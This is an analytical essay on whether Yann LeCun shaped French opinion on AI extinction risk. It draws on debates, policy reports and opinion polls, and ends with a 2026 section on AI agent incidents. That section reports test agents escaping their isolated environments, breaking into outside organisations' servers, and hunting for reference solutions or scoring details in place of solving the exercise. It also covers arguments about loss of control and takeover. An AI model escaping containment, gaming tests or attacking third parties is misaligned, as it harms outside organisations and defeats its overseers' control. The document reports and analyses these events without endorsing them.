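Bengio is the critic who most clearly answers LeCun by name. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he recalled taking part in many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", whose views on some AI safety questions were very different from his own. He also wrote that he had learned about the efforts of powerful lobbies against regulation, while LeCun accuses the companies that warn of extinction of seeking regulatory capture.

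Bengio made a more practical argument in the French press. His November 2023 article in Le Monde argued for binding rules on grounds that readers could accept without believing in superintelligence. This approach may have won him French allies such as Chatila, but it also left out his reasons for fearing extinction.

One argument between LeCun and Bengio began when LeCun asked on Facebook for experts who do not believe in an extinction threat to speak up. Bengio debated him in the comments, according to The Peak's newsletter article *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. Bengio thought rapid development would soon produce AI systems with too much power, and he had called on the world's governments to form a group to defend humanity.

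LeCun thought that many experts already agreed with him but were keeping quiet, and his request was an attempt to get them to speak publicly. If some of them did, opinion among scientists would stay the same, but journalists would hear more sceptics and the public tone would change. A French researcher who first publicly dismissed existential risk shortly after his post would therefore be a plausible example of LeCun's influence, even if they had held that opinion for twenty years.

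More recently, in May 2026, LeCun told Axios that predictions of doom were "extremely destructive", as Fortune (2026) reported. He advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in exaggerating the power of their products, and to listen to economists about jobs. He also said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction.

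The remark about students is a good reason to speak carefully to teenagers, but a frightening claim can still be true. The advice about chief executives does not apply to CeSIA or Pause IA, which have no models to sell, although organisations that exist to prevent a danger do need people to believe in it.

### How Ifri described the quarrel

In June 2024, three months after the AI Commission's report, the Paris international relations institute Ifri published *Les risques de l'IA* (Pajot, 2024), a study of the stories people tell about AI. Benjamin Pajot, who used to work on digital questions at the foreign ministry, describes two main currents of opinion about the future of AI. One expects technology to solve almost any problem, and the other is pessimistic, even alarmist. He thinks both come from Silicon Valley, although I. J. Good, who imagined the intelligence explosion, was British.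 Pajot adds that the two sometimes overlap because many people in both camps want to build AGI, and he names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis among those it fascinates.

Pajot's study quotes LeCun's phrase "nouvel âge des Lumières" ("a new age of Enlightenment") as an example of the grand promises that surround AI, alongside others' talk of an era of abundance. Pajot also explains why Meta defends open models. In his account, their supporters include research communities and small companies, but also large companies that have fallen behind or gain from an open market. Most French institutions introduce LeCun as a founder of his field, so it is unusual for a French study to quote him as one of several interested parties.

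Pajot is less even-handed about the risks themselves. He separates real risks from "fantasmés" (imagined) ones, and gives disinformation, market concentration, environmental damage and inequality their own headings, but not loss of control. He also suspects some companies of directing regulators' attention towards long-term risks. His priorities are therefore much like those of the official French reports, yet he treats LeCun with the same suspicion as everyone else, which is hard to explain if LeCun was the source of those priorities.

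### Why signatures are a weak measure

The number of researchers in each country who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 or the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence depends on several things besides their opinions. A much lower count for France than for Britain or Germany would therefore not by itself show that LeCun held French researchers back.

The comparison depends partly on how experts are assigned to countries. Bengio was born in France but works in Canada, so he could count for either. Each side has so few famous names that moving one or two can change the comparison.

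Signature counts also depend on how many people could have signed. If opinion is the same, a country with three times as many AI professors should produce about three times as many signatures. Researchers who knew the American staff of the Center for AI Safety were also more likely to hear about its statement in time to sign. A missing name may belong to someone who never saw the text or to someone who, like LeCun, read it and refused.

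The texts also contain different demands. A researcher can think that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they believe no government could enforce it. Signatures on milder texts are no easier to interpret. Chatila signed Bengio's article despite doubting superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to put him in either camp based on one signature. A useful figure would be the share of researchers who agreed with a text out of all those who received it, which can't be calculated from a list of names.

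### What the French public says

Polls avoid most of these problems because the pollster chooses the sample. But the wording of their questions is a problem, because "danger", "threat" and "loss of control" mean very different things to different people.

The French pollster Cluster17 questioned 2,242 adults online on 15 and 16 April 2023, after the pause letter and about six weeks before the extinction statement. In its *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), 28 per cent called AI a danger for humanity, 8 per cent called it progress for humanity and 51 per cent said it was both, with a margin of error of about two points. Almost four in five saw some danger, though some could have been thinking of unemployment or fake news rather than existential risk.

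Cluster17 asked again between 4 and 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, in a survey of 1,543 people. In its *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), 49 per cent called AI progress, 25 per cent a threat and 26 per cent neither. Most of the apparent rise in those calling it progress, from 8 per cent to 49, probably comes from Cluster17 dropping "for humanity" from the answers and removing the option "both", which half of respondents had chosen in 2023.

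The question on regulation stayed nearly the same, so its trend is more reliable. Support for regulating AI fell from 80 to 74 per cent, support for letting it develop freely rose from 6 to 14 per cent, and support for preventing its development fell from 8 to 5 per cent. The public became a little more relaxed, but about five times as many people still wanted AI regulated as wanted it to develop freely.

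The second poll also suggests what people had in mind. Among respondents, 60 per cent saw AI as a threat to news and information and 49 per cent as a threat to culture, but only 7 per cent saw it as a threat in medicine, where 76 per cent called it an opportunity. The answers concern particular uses of AI, and Cluster17 did not ask whether machines might escape control.

France is unusual in international comparisons. English, Posthofen and colleagues, in a paper for the polling company YouGov, report surveys from September and December 2025 about AI's effect on society and on the economy. The figures below are the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones.

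| Country | Effect on society | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | +20 | +18 |
| Romania | +17 | +12 |
| Italy | +3 | +5 |
| Netherlands | +2 | +10 |
| Poland | +1 | +10 |
| Canada | −2 | +7 |
| Germany | −5 | +5 |
| Australia | −10 | −2 |
| France | −13 | −14 |
| United States | −23 | −6 |
| Great Britain | −23 | −10 |

French respondents were the most pessimistic of all about AI's effect on the economy, and the most pessimistic in the EU countries surveyed about its effect on society. YouGov reports that 44 per cent of French respondents expected AI to affect society badly, while 31 per cent expected a good effect. In each of the seven EU countries surveyed, a majority thought effective regulation mattered more than free development, even if regulation slowed AI down.

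Other pollsters rank the countries differently. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including France, whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, concern in that survey was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil. Italy is slightly positive in the YouGov table but among the most worried countries in Pew's, so a country's rank depends heavily on the question. Social Europe reports that 44 per cent of French respondents in one European survey were neutral about AI or answered "don't know".

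None of these questions is about extinction, but YouGov asked about it in nine countries, including France, in the summer of 2025. Respondents could choose up to three items from a list as the most likely causes of human extinction. On average, 61 per cent chose nuclear war, 40 per cent climate change, 30 per cent a pandemic, 14 per cent the death of the bees and 13 per cent robots or artificial intelligence.

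English and colleagues infer that the public is unlikely to see AI as an existential threat. That is probably right for most people, but the survey question doesn't fully support it, because someone who gives AI a one in twenty chance of ending humanity could still choose three other causes first. The 13 per cent is also an average across the nine countries, and the French figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

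A poll that CeSIA commissioned from the French pollster OpinionWay gives a very different impression. CeSIA published the results before a meeting of G7 ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that 75 per cent of respondents fear a loss of control over certain AI systems and 78 per cent worry that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Only 8 per cent want AI development to go faster, while 42 per cent want to slow it sharply or pause it.

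These numbers need care, because CeSIA campaigns on the subject and published them in its newsletter without the sample size or the exact questions. Losing control of "certain systems" could mean a faulty self-driving car. People also readily say they are worried about a danger when a pollster names it, whereas YouGov's respondents had to rank AI against nuclear war. And if the figures for speeding up and slowing down come from one question, about half of respondents chose neither.

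But evidence from outside CeSIA also suggests that few French people want to hurry. In a Cluster17 poll from 2025, taken the week before Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, 73 per cent thought other sectors deserved investment more than AI did.

GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that the British firm Public First had surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

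### Whether LeCun explains the gap

French officials and the French public clearly differ on the speed and regulation of AI, but it is much less certain that they differ on extinction. The AI Commission told readers not to be afraid, and as far as anyone can tell from YouGov's question, most people did not fear extinction, though they did fear other things.

LeCun seems to have done little to calm the French public. He had been reassuring French audiences since 2016, yet in April 2023 nearly four in five people still saw some danger in AI. Graduates are more likely to have read his interviews, but they saw about as much danger as everyone else. They were also more likely to see progress. In Cluster17's first poll, only 11 per cent of people with a master's degree or more called AI simply a danger, against 41 per cent of those who had left school without the baccalauréat. Including those who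 answered "both" danger and progress, the figures are 74 and 76 per cent.

Between the two polls, while LeCun was arguing his case in public, support for letting AI develop freely rose from 11 to 22 per cent among the most educated. It also rose from 4 to 10 per cent among the least educated, who are less likely to follow disputes between computer scientists. A cause that reached both groups, such as trying ChatGPT, explains these increases more easily than LeCun's influence does. The groups are small, so the true figures could differ noticeably.

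Contact with LeCun and similar wording are less useful as evidence of his influence on the public. Pollsters did not ask these respondents whether they had heard of him, and respondents choose from answers the pollster wrote. A pollster could learn more by showing half of a French sample a short statement by LeCun and the other half one by Bengio, then asking everyone the same question about extinction. A large difference would show that LeCun can change French opinion, but not that he already has.

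Class and politics explain the gap better. In 2023, 44 per cent of Marine Le Pen's voters called AI a danger for humanity, against 19 per cent of Macron's. In 2025, 56 per cent of those who had voted for Macron's party in the 2024 European election wanted France to invest in AI as a priority, twice the national figure. Ministers and the experts they appoint have more in common with Macron's voters. Cluster17's analysts drew the same conclusion in 2023, contrasting an optimistic French elite with a more pessimistic popular France. They had found that only 29 per cent of people trusted France to become a leader in new technology, and by 2025 the figure was 26.

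The public's lack of interest in extinction also has causes that apply outside France, including in countries where LeCun is barely known. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They point out that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives.

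Bengio and Hinton, the most famous scientists who warn of extinction from AI, both work in Canada. Yet in YouGov's surveys Canadians were less gloomy about AI than the French, by 11 points on society and 21 on the economy, the opposite of what we would expect if the most eminent local experts set a country's mood. The questions were not about extinction and the two countries differ in many other ways, but it is hard to see any sign in these figures that LeCun reassured the French or that Bengio and Hinton alarmed Canadians.

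All of these polls are of the public, and LeCun may have influenced only specialists. To find out, one could ask AI researchers in France, Germany, Britain and Canada how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction by a fixed date, and then ask whose arguments on the subject they have read.

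## The French debate of 2026, after the agent incidents and calls to slow down

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the heads of the laboratories that built them began to ask for a slowdown. These events gave French specialists a reason to reconsider whether LeCun was right.

Blanc's (2026) *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer? (la suite)* reports that in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their isolated environment and ran code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking laboratories to improve their models more slowly, to give researchers time to understand the risks.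 KultureGeek's *Donald Trump rejette l'appel à ralentir l'IA et critique le patron d'Anthropic* reports his warning that within six to twelve months a group of agents could take control of much of the internet. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and international cooperation, but not a halt to training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. So did Demis Hassabis, now chief scientist at Google's parent company, according to Reuters' *Comment les acteurs majeurs de l'IA et les gouvernements du monde entier*.

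Nobody died in these incidents and people stayed in charge, so they fall far short of existential risk. But the AI Commission had called loss of control hypothetical in 2024, and now a small version of it had happened. Knowing when the incidents happened also makes it easier to see who changed their mind and who spoke first.

### What LeCun said, from VivaTech to Seoul

LeCun's remarks at VivaTech came too early to be a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. French Tech Journal's account is undated, but it places the talk in the year after Joëlle Pineau, who had led the world-model work at FAIR, left Meta. She left in 2025, which points to the 2026 fair, held in June, a few weeks before the break-in.

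LeCun was already attacking Anthropic by then. In April, when the company held back its Mythos model over security concerns, he dismissed the episode as "BS from self-delusion", according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, and said anyone who blocked the technology as dangerous was a "medieval obscurantist". He saw arrogance and a superiority complex in the idea that only a few people can be trusted to control AI.

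On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, LeCun opened the annual lecture series at Sciences Po, the Paris university where many French politicians studied. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), the audience applauded him when he came in. He said the warnings were partly a way for people to wrap themselves in ethics, and again spoke of a huge superiority complex. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had helped fund Anthropic. The foundation has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Some effective altruists prioritize threats to humanity's future.

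His scientific answer was that LLMs are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence. He said that a machine more intelligent than people would probably exist one day, but not within three years, and that only such a machine could cause the dangers Amodei described.

That last claim is hard to defend after July. Amodei's scenario requires agents that are fast, numerous and good at breaking into computers, but these agents would not need to understand the physical world. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a company without being generally more intelligent than people. The claim also creates a problem for LeCun's own research. Alliancy's journalist ended the article by observing that, by this reasoning, the world models LeCun wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about. LeCun would presumably reply that his designs include guardrails, but nobody has yet shown that they would work.

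His figure of three years is also much less reassuring than the decade or more he gave in 2024. He was probably answering people who expect superintelligence before 2030 rather than giving his own estimate.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, reports that the incidents did not concern LeCun, who called them "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and poor design. He said the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

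LeCun criticized people much more harshly than in his earlier essays. He called effective altruism "super toxic", said its followers in the laboratories suffered from "paranoia", and described Amodei as "completely deluded" and later as "crazy". He also said he worried more about regulatory capture than extinction, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026).

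LeCun's two explanations of the warnings, that Amodei wants to shut out competitors and that he is deluded, are hard to reconcile, because the first makes the warnings a strategy and the second makes them sincere. LeCun also called him honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, and told Fortune that saying AI could kill everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Perfil's columnist rightly replies that conviction and business do not exclude each other. But if Amodei is sincere, his interests are even less useful for judging whether he is right, and LeCun has to show from the evidence that he is wrong.

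In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun told reporters that AI taking over the world was science fiction. The Korean news site iNews24 reported his view that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He thought developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He also said AI would evolve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule. He thought developing AI with proper safety standards was safer than building jet aircraft.

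The exception for mathematics and software is a substantial concession. The July break-in took skill with software, which laboratories also use to build their next models. Amodei argued that AI's growing ability to create its successors had sped up progress dramatically since the summer. If he is right, LeCun can no longer count on gradual progress, which was the strongest part of his case for safety by trial and error. The comparison with jets also depends heavily on the standards, since an authority must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. At Sciences Po, LeCun had said that regulators should apply existing rules to uses of AI in sectors such as health or transport, but an agent that its maker is still testing does not belong to any such sector.

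LeCun had not softened his position by 23 November. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that a mathematician had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with Claude's help. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving and urged people not to hand over control of society to it. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive was "une drôle de superintelligence" ("a funny sort of superintelligence"). This is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", but a system that cannot drive can still do a lot of damage on a network.

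### Why better isolation is not enough

Many people who disagree with LeCun about the danger share his opinion of the sandboxes. In September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also named the laboratories' weak grasp of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". Perfil's columnist observes that Bessent concluded that companies must answer for such failures, while LeCun concluded that there was nothing to fear.

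Better isolation limits what an agent can reach, but it does not explain why the agent tried to reach it. According to Blanc, the investigators found that the agents were looking for the test's reference solutions instead of solving the exercise. METR, which published its own investigation in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In both accounts, the agents attacked a company that was not part of the exercise.

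LeCun can say that the agents did what they were asked only if he means the goal they were scored on, and in that case they resemble Russell's coffee robot. He is probably right that the agents had no will of their own in July, but Russell's argument does not depend on machines having one.

LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2019 reply to Russell that nobody leaves out the brakes. He now says that some of the world's leading laboratories built horrible safeguards and do not understand the subject. If so, his own example shows that competent people under competitive pressure do build systems without adequate safeguards.

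Isolation also works mostly for testing. Customers buy agents to send messages, change files and use other companies' services, so an agent cut off from all of these would be of little use to them.

LeCun's best defence would be that the incidents are the early, harmless failures he had always predicted, and that engineers will learn from them. This could well be right, but learning from failures requires someone to be concerned about them, so "zero concerns" is an odd response from someone who believes in trial and error.

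We may soon know more about how well the engineers learned. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging more than 80 losses of control over agents during tests. According to Blanc, one was another escape in September, after the company had tightened its security. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, LeCun could answer that the new sandbox was also badly designed, but he could explain every escape that way unless he says beforehand what a good sandbox looks like.

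### The paper with Randall Balestriero

On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a machine learning researcher who has often published with him, released a study in which they claim to show that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. Cadot writes in the headline that LeCun "may" have proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality. An AI influencer he quotes wrote more confidently that LeCun had been right.

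If the result holds up, it supports LeCun's view that making LLMs larger is a poor way to build machines that understand their surroundings. It would matter what the two men counted as a better picture of the world, because a model could represent a physical scene very well and still be useless at writing code.

The study has little bearing on existential risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so with whatever understanding of the world they had. A better world model could make LeCun's guardrails more reliable, but it would also help a system with a bad objective plan around the people supervising it.

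The result could even make some risks harder to manage. If small models can match much larger ones, more people will be able to train and run capable models. The AI Act presumes systemic risk only when training uses a very large amount of computing power, so it could miss a small model that was just as capable.

### Mistral's leaders

Arthur Mensch had rejected Amodei's call within weeks and blamed his competitors' negligence. In the same CNBC interview on 29 September, Constantin reports, he said that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next model to close much of the gap.

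In an interview with the radio station France Inter in early October, he explained the incidents much as LeCun does. He said agents had gone beyond their instructions because of faults in design and supervision, not because they could act independently of their developers. According to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he argued that AI "is still software", which runs on physical machines that operators can disconnect. He also thought large companies may have an incentive to stress the risks because this limits competition. He thought the main danger was that two or three companies could control a technology behind much of the world's economic growth.

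The off switch is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator must first notice that something is wrong and may not control the servers involved. OpenAI could not simply unplug the Hugging Face servers on which its agents ran code.

ABC Color's report of the interview does not mention LeCun, and Mensch differs from him on other subjects. In April, LeCun said that Amodei knew nothing about how technological revolutions affect work. But Mensch told France Inter that French students were right to worry, because jobs would change quite deeply within five years. LeCun also told his Sciences Po audience that the big AI companies were all stuck competing on LLM performance and that Europe should take another route. Mensch can hardly agree with that, since Mistral plans to train larger models.

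There is too little evidence to say whether the incidents changed the mind of his co-founder Guillaume Lample, who had forecast in May that superintelligence would come "very soon".

### Ministers and academics

There is not enough evidence to say whether Macron and his ministers sided with Amodei or with LeCun after September, or whether any of them cited either man.

French ministers had their own reasons to dislike a slowdown. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call because he thought it would help China, and a French minister could argue that a slowdown would help both China and the United States. France had also spent three years courting investors and defending Mistral.

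But part of Amodei's plan should appeal to the French government, which had created INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI. He wanted independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as a laboratory's employees, which INESIA's staff could use. A minister could support that proposal while thinking that extinction is a fantasy, so France's requests in negotiations over access to models would be better evidence of its position than a minister's remark about science fiction.

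The evidence about academics is also thin. Sciences Po gave LeCun a prestigious platform at the right moment, but universities normally choose their opening speakers well in advance, so the invitation was probably not a response to Amodei. Applause for a famous scientist doesn't show what the audience thought about extinction risk either.

The most informative academics would be those who had published their opinions before the incidents, such as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers. Ganascia could think that the events of July confirmed both of his opinions, because they look much more like the crisis between automated systems that he was studying in 2017 than like the Singularity he mocked. He could reach that conclusion without relying on LeCun or Amodei.

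### The French press

Le Grand Continent, a Paris review of international affairs, published a full French translation of Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown on the evening of the day it appeared. In the introduction to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) referred to the "risques existentiels" of the AI race, without putting the phrase in quotation marks, and asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. The review also covered Amodei's renewed call for a slowdown at length, in Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* on 3 December.

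In 2024, the AI Commission reported the extinction warning without naming its signatories or giving their reasons. An official who read Le Grand Continent in 2026 would have seen both the names and the reasons, though publishing an essay does not mean agreeing with it.

The technology press gave more space to LeCun. Developpez, a French site for programmers, compared his views with Amodei's in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. The article repeats his argument that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, and says he expects AI to reach the level of a rat, then a dog, before that of a person. It then considers what could prove either man right, arguing in LeCun's favour that current models fail badly at logical reasoning and long-term planning, and that aviation became safe because engineers built aircraft, saw them crash and improved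 them.

These are recognisably LeCun's arguments, including the aircraft comparison. The point about reasoning was already weak by then, and in Seoul LeCun himself made an exception for mathematics and software.

The same site's *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* covered Mensch's CNBC interview alongside warnings that Amodei and other company heads had given the UN Security Council in September. It also reported OpenAI's admission that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer. OpenAI, one of the companies Mensch accused of negligence, had thus partly conceded his point but drawn the opposite conclusion about speed.

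In these articles, as in Numerama's report on Wang, American executives give the warnings and LeCun or Mensch doubts them. Pause IA and CeSIA are French, but a reader who saw only this coverage might take the debate for a quarrel between France and Silicon Valley. These are only a few articles, mostly from specialist sites, so they cannot show how often the national newspapers turned to LeCun rather than to his French critics.

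Commentators in French-speaking Québec heard from a different expert, Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He helped to invent the training method that made chatbots usable, and had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. He warned that AI systems could gain so much power over what happens on Earth that nobody could stop them. Jean-François Lisée, a columnist for the Montreal newspaper Le Devoir, then called for an immediate moratorium.

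Michelle Blanc, a Québec blogger, had written two weeks earlier that AI would probably not kill everyone, though the risk was not zero. After reading Lisée, she judged that the technical core of his warning was sound. She was struck that Christiano's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years had risen from 15 per cent in September to about 50 per cent. The two figures are not comparable, however, because the higher one applies only if the laboratories race ahead without outside control. His one-year estimate rose from 4 to roughly 10 per cent. He calls all these figures subjective judgements.

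The contrast between Québec and France suggests that the choice of speaker matters, though the two differ in many ways and Bengio lives in Montreal. In the autumn of 2026, a famous French institution invited LeCun to speak, while a Toronto lecture series named after Hinton invited Christiano.

### Whether anyone changed sides

Of the French figures above, only LeCun and Mensch have detailed public records from both before and after July, and neither changed sides. LeCun conceded that in mathematics and software, AI does more than repeat human knowledge. Mensch had earlier called extreme risks science fiction and later explained why agents had exceeded their instructions, but he still opposed a slowdown.

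The explanation Mensch shares with LeCun probably did not start with LeCun. Bessent, an American minister, had blamed OpenAI's management by 22 September, and Mensch, a French competitor of OpenAI, spoke of negligence on 29 September, two days before Fortune published its interview with LeCun. LeCun may have said the same thing earlier in private, and he and Mensch know each other from the AI Commission.

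LeCun's and Mensch's wording is close in places. LeCun spoke at Sciences Po of people draping themselves in ethics, and thirteen days later Mensch called the safety debate a cover. But the image is common, and LeCun used it to accuse the people who warn about AI of vanity, while Mensch used it to accuse them of hiding their own carelessness. Mensch's argument about unplugging the machines is not distinctive to LeCun either. The Developpez article shows much clearer signs of LeCun's influence, since it names him and repeats his arguments about evolution and the rat.

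Mensch had many reasons to answer as he did that had nothing to do with LeCun. Mistral had just announced that it was raising €3 billion, partly to buy computing power, and a general slowdown would have made that money harder to justify.

LeCun's influence would be easier to measure if he had changed his mind, as Hinton did in 2023, because French experts who followed him would then have had to either change theirs or disagree with him. He held firm, so anyone who agreed with him in June could still agree with him in December, whether they trusted his judgement or simply had the same interests as before.
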